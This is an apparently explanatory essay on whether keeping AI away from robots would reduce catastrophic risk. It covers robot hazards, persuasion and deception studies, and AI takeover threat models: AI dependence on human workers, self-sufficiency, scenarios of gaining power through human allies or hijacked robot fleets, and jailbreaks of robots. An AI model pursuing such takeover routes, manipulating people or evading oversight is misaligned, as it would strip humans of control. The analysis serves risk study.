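The best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, according to Hindustan Times, and robots can follow spoken instructions in cluttered spaces. But their sense of touch is far worse than that of people, who can find a single grain of sand with a fingertip. Reliability is another weakness, because doing a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once, especially in a dusty factory, in a greasy kitchen or outdoors.

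Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that humanoid robots already work in factories, though mostly in trials. A robot from the American company Figure AI spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it placed parts in welding fixtures and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Its successor arrived in June 2026 to sort loose parts onto trolleys. A specialised machine is still cheaper and more reliable than a group of humanoids for repetitive welding.

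Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that 16,500 were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, over four times as many as a year earlier. But Hindustan Times reports that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, data collection or research.

Robots that perform impressively can still fail when conditions change. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, uses the term "blind gymnast" for a robot that performs a routine learned in simulation well but fails when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. Kadam and Parsa review similar evidence for vision-language-action models (VLAs), some of which fail when the scene changes slightly, despite nearly perfect benchmark scores.

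Robots are well behind language models in general competence, so the first AGI is less likely to be a robot trained from scratch by RL than it may have seemed in 2022. A more realistic worry is that a very capable language model comes first and someone soon uses it to control a robot.

### Hazards of a physical action space

In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to a basic difference between robots and systems without bodies: physical forces can amplify a robot's error before anything corrects it. A heavy arm moving the wrong way already has momentum, while a wrong word stays on the screen until somebody acts on it.

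This makes trial and error dangerous. A language model can get an equation wrong a thousand times in training without hurting anyone, but a robot that learned to carry hot oil the way VLAC learned to scoop rice might burn someone dozens of times. Developers can choose tasks where failure does little harm, or have a person ready to take over, as Amin and colleagues sometimes did, but both precautions limit what the robot can learn by itself.

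The physical world is also hard to reset. Razied wanted operators to reset a language model before each question, which they can do perfectly by clearing the conversation and reloading the same weights. Clearing a robot's memory does not clean up the oil it spilled. Feng and colleagues include recoverability in their definition of safety because physical actions are typically irreversible. Software actions can be irreversible too, as when a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file, but backups protect files far better than any safeguard protects a hand from injury.

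Robots issue commands too quickly for a person to approve each movement. At 50 commands a second, a robot that takes 200 seconds to make an espresso issues 10,000 commands. A person could approve the steps that π∗0.6 writes in words, but "pick up the coffee cup" does not specify how hard to grip or which path the arm will take. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that safety filters for text do not check whether a movement suits the machine and its surroundings. A robot also cannot always wait for approval. A coding agent can pause for a day between commands, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall on someone.

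Practising in simulation keeps people out of danger but creates another hazard, because a simulator never matches the world exactly. RL can make the mismatch worse by rewarding a policy for exploiting flaws in the simulator's physics. Some developers now train robots in world models, which generate interactive video of realistic scenes, but these models struggle with situations outside their own training data. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that generated experience cannot replace measurements from real hardware or safety mechanisms that work independently of the policy.

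### What limits the harm

Independent mechanisms are possible because engineers can measure physical danger. ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work beside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules at one metre per second and 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. A speed limit in the motor controller therefore caps the arm's energy, whatever the policy outputs. Engineers can't cap the harm a sentence can do in this way, because that harm depends on what the sentence means and who reads it.

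Hindustan Times notes that a machine strong enough for heavy labour is probably a danger to people nearby, so safety rules that keep robots weak or slow also prevent them from doing some of the jobs people want them for.

Robots are also limited by being physical objects. A robot works in one place, at about the pace of a person, where others can see it. Copying a language model's weights costs almost nothing, but every additional robot needs motors, batteries and a factory to build it. Humanoids from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, cost an average of 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025.

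People can also disconnect a robot if its policy runs on a computer elsewhere, and the robot's battery runs down. Kadam and Parsa found that where developers named their hardware, the main model ran on a desktop or data-centre processor, and robots often received their commands over a network. Cutting that connection would stop such a robot or leave it with only a simple controller. This protection will weaken as smaller models and better chips let robots run the whole policy on board.

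The limits on distance and cost are weakening too. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* received updates to one shared policy, so a serious flaw in an update could have affected all of them. Feng and colleagues treat the cloud services that train and update robots as a separate layer of their safety framework, because faults and attacks can spread from those services to physical machines. Unitree's average price fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

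### Accidents, misuse and catastrophe

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort the risks of robots and other physical AI systems into four groups. Physical risks cover deliberate and accidental harm. Informational risks include spying through a robot's sensors and spreading falsehoods. Economic risks include job losses and the concentration of power. Social risks include discrimination, unclear liability and unhealthy attachments to machines. Only some of these risks involve injury, and few could become catastrophic.

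Accidents are the risk most clearly connected to having a body. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but give no figures. They also describe possible accidents, such as a humanoid setting a full glass of milk on a sloping table, or a swarm of robots running people over while trying to free itself from a jam. *Physical AI* recommends reporting safety incidents and human interventions alongside success rates when robots are tested. Comparable counts across many robots would show whether RL makes them more dangerous to bystanders than imitation does.

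Deliberate misuse has received more attention from researchers. Perlo and colleagues report that commercial robots have inherited a weakness to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safety training. An attacker might use one to make a robot drive into people or set off explosives. Jailbreaks exploit the language model, while other attacks target the sensors, for example by shining false laser signals at a vehicle's obstacle detector. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 500 papers on attacks and defences, and the dangers it lists are mostly collisions, injuries, failed navigation and breaches of privacy.

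The risk closest to a catastrophe in Perlo and colleagues' taxonomy is a coup. Robot owners would depend less on human workers and so have less reason to consider their needs, and this concentration of power might eventually help someone seize a government. This is an argument about misuse by people, not an observed result. Perlo and colleagues focus on civilian robots, although armed drones are a more obvious way to cause mass deaths.

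The evidence on robots, such as injury reports from factories, therefore mainly concerns harm to people near a machine. It supports speed limits and emergency stops, but it hardly tests Razied's claim about catastrophe, because whether robots would help an AI take power depends on what a far more capable system would need them for.

### One model for text and movement

A taboo on robots also requires a way to separate robotics from research on language models. In π∗0.6, about four fifths of the parameters belong to Gemma 3, and the model that estimates its progress also started as a version of Gemma 3. VLAC controls a robot arm by writing numbers. Google built Gemini Robotics on its Gemini models. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) describes a recent member of that family, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, as a general model for coding, research and agent tasks. Work that makes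 such a family better at understanding images or planning for office tasks can also give robots a better starting point.

How much robots gain from web data is less certain. Kadam and Parsa describe tests on π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, in which training on web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data. Its effect on overall success was not statistically significant, and data from other robots and environments mattered more in unfamiliar homes. Training for movement can also damage what a model learned from the web. Some developers prevent this by stopping the action expert's training signal from reaching the language model.

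Progress in robotics also helps language models, though the evidence for this is thinner. PPO came out of research on RL for games and simulated robots, and developers later used it to tune chatbots. Kadam and Parsa also report that PaLM-E, a Google model from 2023, benefited from training on a mixture of robot, vision and language tasks. Most of the benefit so far has gone from language models to robots.

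It is therefore hard to say which research the taboo would forbid. A ban on training with motor commands would cover π∗0.6 but not its language model. It would also miss Astra, a language model that OpenAI did not design for the physical world. Hindustan Times reports that Astra, when connected to a robotic arm and a video feed, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. To cover both systems, a rule would have to govern what people connect to a model, and it would apply to everyone who uses a model, not only AI researchers.

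## How a system that only writes text can cause harm

Keeping models away from robots would reduce catastrophic risk only if a model could do much less damage without actuators than with them. The user who told Razied that a general language model sounded like a "manipulation machine" doubted this, since a system that can get people to act for it may not need actuators.

In reply, Razied cited isolation, resets and people's skill at detecting manipulation. Razied also argued that a model would be unlikely to try manipulating a team of AI researchers, even if it could, because the posts and books in its training data contain few examples of anyone doing so successfully.

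### How persuasive language models are

Language models can now persuade people better than expert humans can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

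The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching from the same AI narrowed this gap but did not close it. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

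The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Operators could impose a similar limit as a safeguard, but this would also make the model a poor research assistant.

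The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

This weakens Razied's point about training data. Manipulating AI researchers may be rare in human writing, but piling up facts and arguments is common, and that was enough to change people's minds. Post-training can add to the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

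Manipulative tactics may add little to a language model's influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy conversations, 30% of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when it was instructed to use them, compared with 9% when it was not. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective. The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where one version strengthened people's existing views less often than a set of information cards did.

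Razied predicted that models would master deep mathematics before manipulation. That prediction has also failed for ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, both released well before AI solved the century-old mathematics problems that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions.

But the prediction was about people on their guard, and volunteers discussing policy have little reason to be. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and warned them that their chat partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% of the time with a human who was also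 paid to persuade. People would have made some of these mistakes alone, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one. Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while the humans' did not. So wariness helps, but it did not cancel the model's advantage. Researchers who expected manipulation and could read a model's logs would be harder to manipulate than anyone in these experiments.

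### How well people detect deception

Razied thought that human brains might be exceptionally good at detecting manipulation. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 206 experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths unaided. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies.

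To see how little this helps, suppose that one in ten of a model's answers is deceptive and that a reader judges them with the same accuracy. The chance that an answer is deceptive, given that the reader suspects it, is

(0.1 × 0.47) / (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39) ≈ 12%

The reader's suspicion has raised the probability only from 10% to 12%. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* objects that 54% is reliably better than chance, so people have some ability to detect lies. That is true, but a real ability can still be too weak to serve as a safeguard.

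Most of those experiments tested judgements of human liars. Hackenburg and colleagues studied text conversations, including those with AI. They found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

In everyday life, people usually discover lies by checking. Junger and colleagues cite a study in which 32% of lies came to light through other people and 18% through physical evidence, while only 15% came to light as the liar told them. In their own survey of 958 Dutch people who had recently avoided a fraud, 69% said they had recognised it from what they knew about fraud. Such knowledge would be less useful against a trick nobody had seen before.

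Software might help people detect lies, if they trust it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an accurate lie detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who saw its verdicts but made the final decision themselves scored 0.76, while people given an inaccurate detector scored 0.57. The first group would have scored higher by always accepting the detector's verdict.

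Checking a model's claims before acting on them is therefore a better defence than trying to sense dishonesty, but checking takes time. In the study of everyday lies, about 40% took more than a week to discover.

### Isolation and resetting

An isolated model has no connection to the internet or to other machines, so it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Isolation reduces the number of readers and lets the operator record every answer, but someone must still read the answers for the model to be useful. Developers don't isolate their leading models this way, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

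A reset erases the model's record of earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its approach to a particular reader. The persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' main experiments typically lasted six exchanges, and a model that was reset after each one could not have built on what the person had just written.

Longer deceptions depend even more on memory. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend or court victims by text for weeks before asking them to invest. They had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. The AI earned more trust, and 46% of people complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample is small, but the study tests a relationship rather than a single conversation. Resetting the AI each day would have ruined the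 deception. But a real scammer would save the messages and give them back to the model, so a reset protects far better against a model's own long-term aims than against an operator's.

A reset also doesn't undo any effect an answer has already had on its reader. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But these participants had usually had only brief exposure to the AI, and someone who consults a chatbot every day might renew the effect before it fades.

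Users also carry text from one session to the next. An engineer who asks for the next part of a design will paste in the earlier parts. The document then serves as the model's memory, so a flaw the model introduced in one session can shape its advice in a later one.

A model can influence people without any memory. Every copy has the same weights, so if the model leans towards one opinion, it will tend to push all its users the same way. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, models shifted people's opinions even when they weren't instructed to persuade anyone. People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less, many users demanded it back.

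### People who carry out instructions

A model that only writes text can cause physical harm through people who follow its instructions. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says an AI could get people to act for it by paying, tricking, blackmailing or just asking them, and compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that an agent that hires a person gains that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car, moving objects or meeting someone.

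RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can post tasks and pay people to do them, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on one day that month. At least 99 had come through software channels, though a person may have been behind some of them. The median payment was $25 per worker. Some tasks helped commit fraud, for example by having workers create accounts in bulk or impersonate someone.

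Workers could see what a task required but not what it was for. They also couldn't tell whether a person or a program was hiring them, because the site listed nearly every poster as human, including all 99 that had used software channels. Screening would be easy to add, since seven simple rules flagged 52 of the tasks with one false alarm.

So far, the marketplace has given AI little ability to act in the physical world. Workers could do 92% of the tasks remotely, and Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, described its success in October as symbolic for now. A model that only shows text to a reader could not use the marketplace by itself, because it would need digital tools or a person to post a task and pay for it.

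People may also act from conviction, without pay. The donations to Save the Children show that a model can persuade people to act, but giving a few pence to a respected charity is very different from helping with a serious crime. Whether the person is paid or persuaded, the model supplies the instructions and the reason to follow them, and the person does the physical work. That person can refuse, but may have no reason to if the task looks harmless.

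### Software that runs infrastructure

Software already controls many of the machines in water plants, railways and hospitals, so an attacker who takes over the software doesn't need a robot. A model that only writes text can help by describing a security flaw, writing a program that exploits it, or writing a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password, but a person still has to run the program or send the message. An agent can do this itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

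In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reproduces a summary of their letter. The warning was a forecast, and some signatories sell products that defend against such attacks.

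No person has to take the final physical step in an attack like this, because software controls the pump or signal. Staff respond afterwards by closing a valve by hand or restoring a system from backups. The damage depends on how quickly they notice the attack and how much they can run without computers.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Knowledge can be dangerous even before anyone uses it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had independently found, while testing unreleased models, flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods.

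Cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. Gongora, in *Digital security*, gives the example of multiplying two very large prime numbers, which is much easier than recovering them from the product. A shortcut for reversing such a calculation could expose bank transactions, medical records and state secrets. It could also let an attacker pose as someone's bank, because computers use cryptography to check that the bank is genuine. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that Britain's railways, motorways and airports are among the systems most at risk.

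The two companies found no immediate threat to the public, but three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned of a "significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security researcher who explains that the companies and the NSA were answering different questions. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption. A method that arrives in 2035 could therefore expose a record that has to stay secret until 2041. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use. The official added that newer methods already protected 70% of the country's internet traffic.

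This is a difficult case for Razied's picture of a safe and useful model. Razied expected deep mathematics to arrive early and thought a model with such abilities would be "a great tool to have". In this case the mathematics itself is the hazard, because a method for breaking a code fits into a text answer, and a model can write it without an actuator or a goal of its own. People who have read the method will still know it after the model is reset.

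The case also shows why it helps for people to see a result before anyone acts on it. The researchers told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, which gave others time to replace the vulnerable algorithms. To exploit the weaknesses, someone would still have to rediscover or steal the method and build a working attack.

That advantage depends on who makes the discovery first. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the NSA had reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Restraint had been less important in July, when Anthropic's researchers used Claude to improve attacks on two other algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with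 Claude* (2026) explains that they could publish those results because no system in use was affected.

### Scientific advice to a malicious user

A model that can write a correct scientific paper can also advise someone who wants to make a weapon. It can explain published work, suggest why an experiment failed and save a novice months of study. The user still has to obtain materials and equipment, do the practical work and avoid being caught. A written procedure also leaves out much of the skill that comes from practice.

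A novice who does well on written questions might still fail in the laboratory, so scores on questions alone can exaggerate the danger. Researchers therefore need to measure knowledge and practical ability separately. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures knowledge, with written questions and programming tasks for people without training in biology. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) measured practical ability by having 153 novices work in a real laboratory over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models.

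*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This is speculation about a system far more capable than Razied's, but it shows that the people who matter most are those with laboratory access. A company that sells biological materials can refuse an order regardless of what the customer has learned from a model.

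### When people supply the goals

Arguments about AI takeover, including Carlsmith's, usually concern systems that make their own plans and understand how power would help carry them out. But people can supply the plans and the understanding for a system that has neither. For example, a government agency might have a model that is superhuman at hacking, persuasion and analysis but has no aims. Officials would decide whom to target, when to act and when to hide, and the model would do the skilled work at each step. If the officials used it to seize permanent control of a country or the world, everyone else would lose as much as they would to a rogue AI.

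Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent. It had no goals, and the people behind it spent years planning. If this argument is right, catastrophe could come sooner than the usual arguments imply, because it requires less of the AI. Making the AI a better tool would not help, as Karnofsky conceded in 2011 when he worried about a person using his tool to take over the world.

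The reply is that people are a weak point in such a plan. They have to communicate, move money and buy equipment, which leaves traces, and any of them may refuse to take part or may inform the police. If each of n people independently has a probability p of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten people and a 10% chance each, this is about 65%.

However, a planner can lower p by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks, like those on RentAHuman. If each person has only a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that anyone notices falls to about 10%. AI can also lower n by replacing some of the people. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one scam operation spent most of their work on text conversations, which language models could largely take over. Much of what researchers know about these operations comes from the people who worked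 in them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 115 of these workers, most of whom were survivors of human trafficking. An automated operation would have far fewer people who could escape and describe it.

The reply therefore depends on how much of a plan still requires people who understand what they are doing. Language models already reduce the number of people needed for writing, persuasion and programming. They have done much less to replace the people who handle materials, repair machines or guard buildings, and those people can still stop work if they realise what it is for.

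## Whether robots make an AI takeover more likely

Every AI system now runs on chips, power stations and data centres that people maintain and guard. If an AI tried to take over, that is, to gain control that people could not reverse, those workers could in principle stop it by refusing to work. Robots able to do their jobs would remove that safeguard, which is the best reason to think that a taboo on physical action by AI would reduce catastrophic risk.

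### An AI population that needs nobody

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR defines the point at which this dependence would end. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it and its machinery could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could fit some extra copies of themselves on the same hardware by improving their software, but further growth would mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon, etching chips and building new power stations. In the long run they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the pollution from their own industry, which would take scientific research that people have not yet done.

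Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI with all the necessary skills would still not be self-sufficient if people did the maintenance and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that this shortage would last more than a couple of years, because companies would rush to automate the production of AI once they could. But a restriction on robots could prolong the shortage, which would postpone self-sufficiency even if AI research carried on as before.

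### The argument from dependence

AI Impacts, a research group, gives the fullest version of the argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. With Cotra's definition added, it has five premises:

1. AI runs on hardware that wears out. The chips that run large models last about five to seven years, and countless parts of an electricity grid can break.
2. Repairing and replacing this hardware takes physical labour. Advanced chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, which is spread across the world.
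3. Without capable robots, that labour is human.
4. An AI that killed these workers, or turned them against it, would destroy what keeps it running.
5. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to avoid this, because it can't pursue them once it has stopped running.

If all five are true, the lack of capable robots restrains an AI that might otherwise turn on people, and building such robots removes the restraint.

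The last premise may not hold for an AI without long-term goals, since it might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power, but concedes that some people kill others and then themselves. Dependence would not protect against an AI that behaved that way.

An AI would need more than good robot hands to become independent of people. Most people's hands could do the work in a chip factory, but very few people have the skills, and engineers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship. An AI would have to practise every step before it could be confident of surviving alone. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI running a chip factory far more easily than one lying about its goals. An AI's dependence on people therefore gives them a warning as well as a means of resistance.

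One reader objected that the argument leaves out partial solutions that would be obvious to an AI trying to solve the problem. For example, an AI that could manage on 1% of the world's chips might keep the rest as spares. Chip wear would then become a problem much later, though a grid failure could still stop the AI early. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time but thought the important question was how long, which the argument does not establish.

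The restraint also weakens well before all the workers become unnecessary because, as in a human plot, fewer participants means fewer people who might raise the alarm. If each worker independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does falls from 63% with 1,000 workers to about 10% with 100. A smaller workforce is also easier to deceive, pay or threaten.

### Killing everyone and ruling everyone

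In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin distinguishes between outcomes that arguments about takeover often combine, only one of which requires robots that can work without people.

| Outcome | Does it require independent robots? |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and then fails for lack of maintenance | No |
| AI rules over people, who go on working for it | No |
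| AI kills everyone and continues to run the world | Yes |

Turchin was responding to Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which a superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves. Such machines would be quick to build and hard to detect, and with them the AI would no longer depend on human labour or vulnerable data centres. Many people find this far-fetched, so Turchin asked whether AI could cause extinction if neither extreme superintelligence nor nanotechnology were possible.

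In Turchin's answer, an AI first gains power in one country through human figureheads, then builds an economy of robots there, and finally attacks everyone else. The second step is the most dangerous for the AI, because other countries could see the construction and bomb it before it was finished. Turchin guesses that building the economy might take about a year, with chip factories the main difficulty. That seems optimistic, since he says the economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world's.

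Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar conclusion about extinction. According to The Sociable, they thought an AI would need four things to threaten human extinction: the aim of causing it, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

A taboo on robots could therefore prevent the outcome in the last row of the table for as long as the taboo held. It would do less to prevent the outcome in the middle row, which also counts as a catastrophe if people never regain control.

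### Robots that are already in place

Robots could also help an AI that still needed people. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, argued that AI currently has to act mostly through people to do physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. A robot army that could reach remote islands and maintain itself would remove the need for human cooperation. A catastrophe might take far less than an army, such as a system that could attack world leaders or run a biology laboratory by itself.

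Coefficient Giving wants to fund people to track robotics for this reason. It found good technical research on robots but almost nobody asking what that research implies for self-sufficiency or catastrophic risk. Progress could also speed up suddenly. The largest models for robot manipulation are trained with only about 1% of the computing power used for the leading models in other fields. They seem to lack data, which would become more plentiful as more robots came into use.

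An attacker could also take over robots that other people had bought. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update might put millions of robots under the control of a hostile state or a misaligned AI. They are most concerned about robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson add that having a body may make an AI much harder to shut off.

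Vermeer and colleagues also describe how the dependence could reverse. If robots had taken over most repair work, there might be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. People's power and water would then depend on machines that an AI could control.

Their recommendations are much narrower than Razied's taboo. They suggest keeping AGI out of the software that directly controls a robot, installing updates only through a cable at an authorised station, and leaving out any ability that a robot's job doesn't require. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They would ban a few combinations, such as armed general-purpose robots in civilian use. But they found that all or nearly all broad restrictions would damage the economy, and they expect bans to be hard to enforce because manufacturers could obey the wording while defeating the purpose.

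These measures make robots harder to misuse, but they would not keep AI dependent on people. Specialised machines, none of them very dangerous alone, might together run the mines, power stations and chip factories. A rule meant to preserve that dependence would have to reserve some essential jobs for people. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI proposed roughly that, suggesting a ban on robots that can do physical work only people can do now, so that computers still need us to maintain them.

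### Taking power before building robots

The main objection to the dependence argument is that an AI could take power first and keep people working. Cotra accepts that AI systems might hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The systems could also become self-sufficient by tricking or forcing people into building what they needed.

Karnofsky, who had proposed Tool AI ten years earlier, argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without bodies. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. Their allies could rent servers and buy land, where the AIs could later set up robots to manufacture military equipment. In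 this scenario, the robots come towards the end of the takeover, so a shortage of them at the start wouldn't prevent it.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that people who had lost control to an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. For example, it could have people build their own replacements over decades.

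An AI that ruled through human workers instead of robots would have to keep them obedient for years, and any large group of them could strike or sabotage the equipment. AI Impacts thinks that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because people with those skills live in many countries and may have little in common. This makes a takeover without robots less secure, but dictatorships have often lasted for decades on the labour of people who did not support them.

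### How soon AI could do without people

If robots could not replace people for fifty years, a taboo on them would make little difference to the first AGIs. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could sustain itself without people in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in 2026. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, and had said in her January essay that it might arrive within five. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

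Lee's estimate comes largely from reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown much larger since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back, and he sees a similar pattern in driverless taxis. Even after someone builds a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before at least 100 million cheap, reliable robots are at work.

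He also thinks robots' bodies are a problem. They have a poor sense of touch, and they can't heal or keep working for decades as human bodies can. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would not pay for itself.

Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' brains. If she is right, better AI would make the humanoids already in production much more useful. She expects companies to automate chip production because demand for AI chips is outrunning supply. She also considers a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

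Lee and Cotra also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work because it was profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

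Cotra and Lee then debated how many people AI would need in the meantime. Cotra guessed that it needs tens of millions today and thought that a large AI population might eventually need only thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee expected the number to stay far higher, because a robot at a particular mine in Chile would still need someone there to do the 1% of the job it cannot do, as would robots in forests, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

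The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, uses American jobs data to estimate what kinds of work an economy would need if it existed only to build more robots and chips. More than half of the labour is either unnecessary or possible to do remotely. Another 6% is operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% is inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual skill. About half of that 33% is in factories, which are the easiest places to automate. Installation, maintenance and repair make up about 6% of all the labour.

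The post concludes that an AGI could learn to operate robots for most of this work and that only a few per cent of it, such as plugging in cables by feel behind a panel, is beyond today's machines. This supports Cotra's view that intelligence is the main obstacle. But if 30 million people now do the work (an invented figure, in line with Cotra's guess), 3% of them is still 900,000. That is far more than the thousands Cotra has in mind, and it would leave many workers able to resist.

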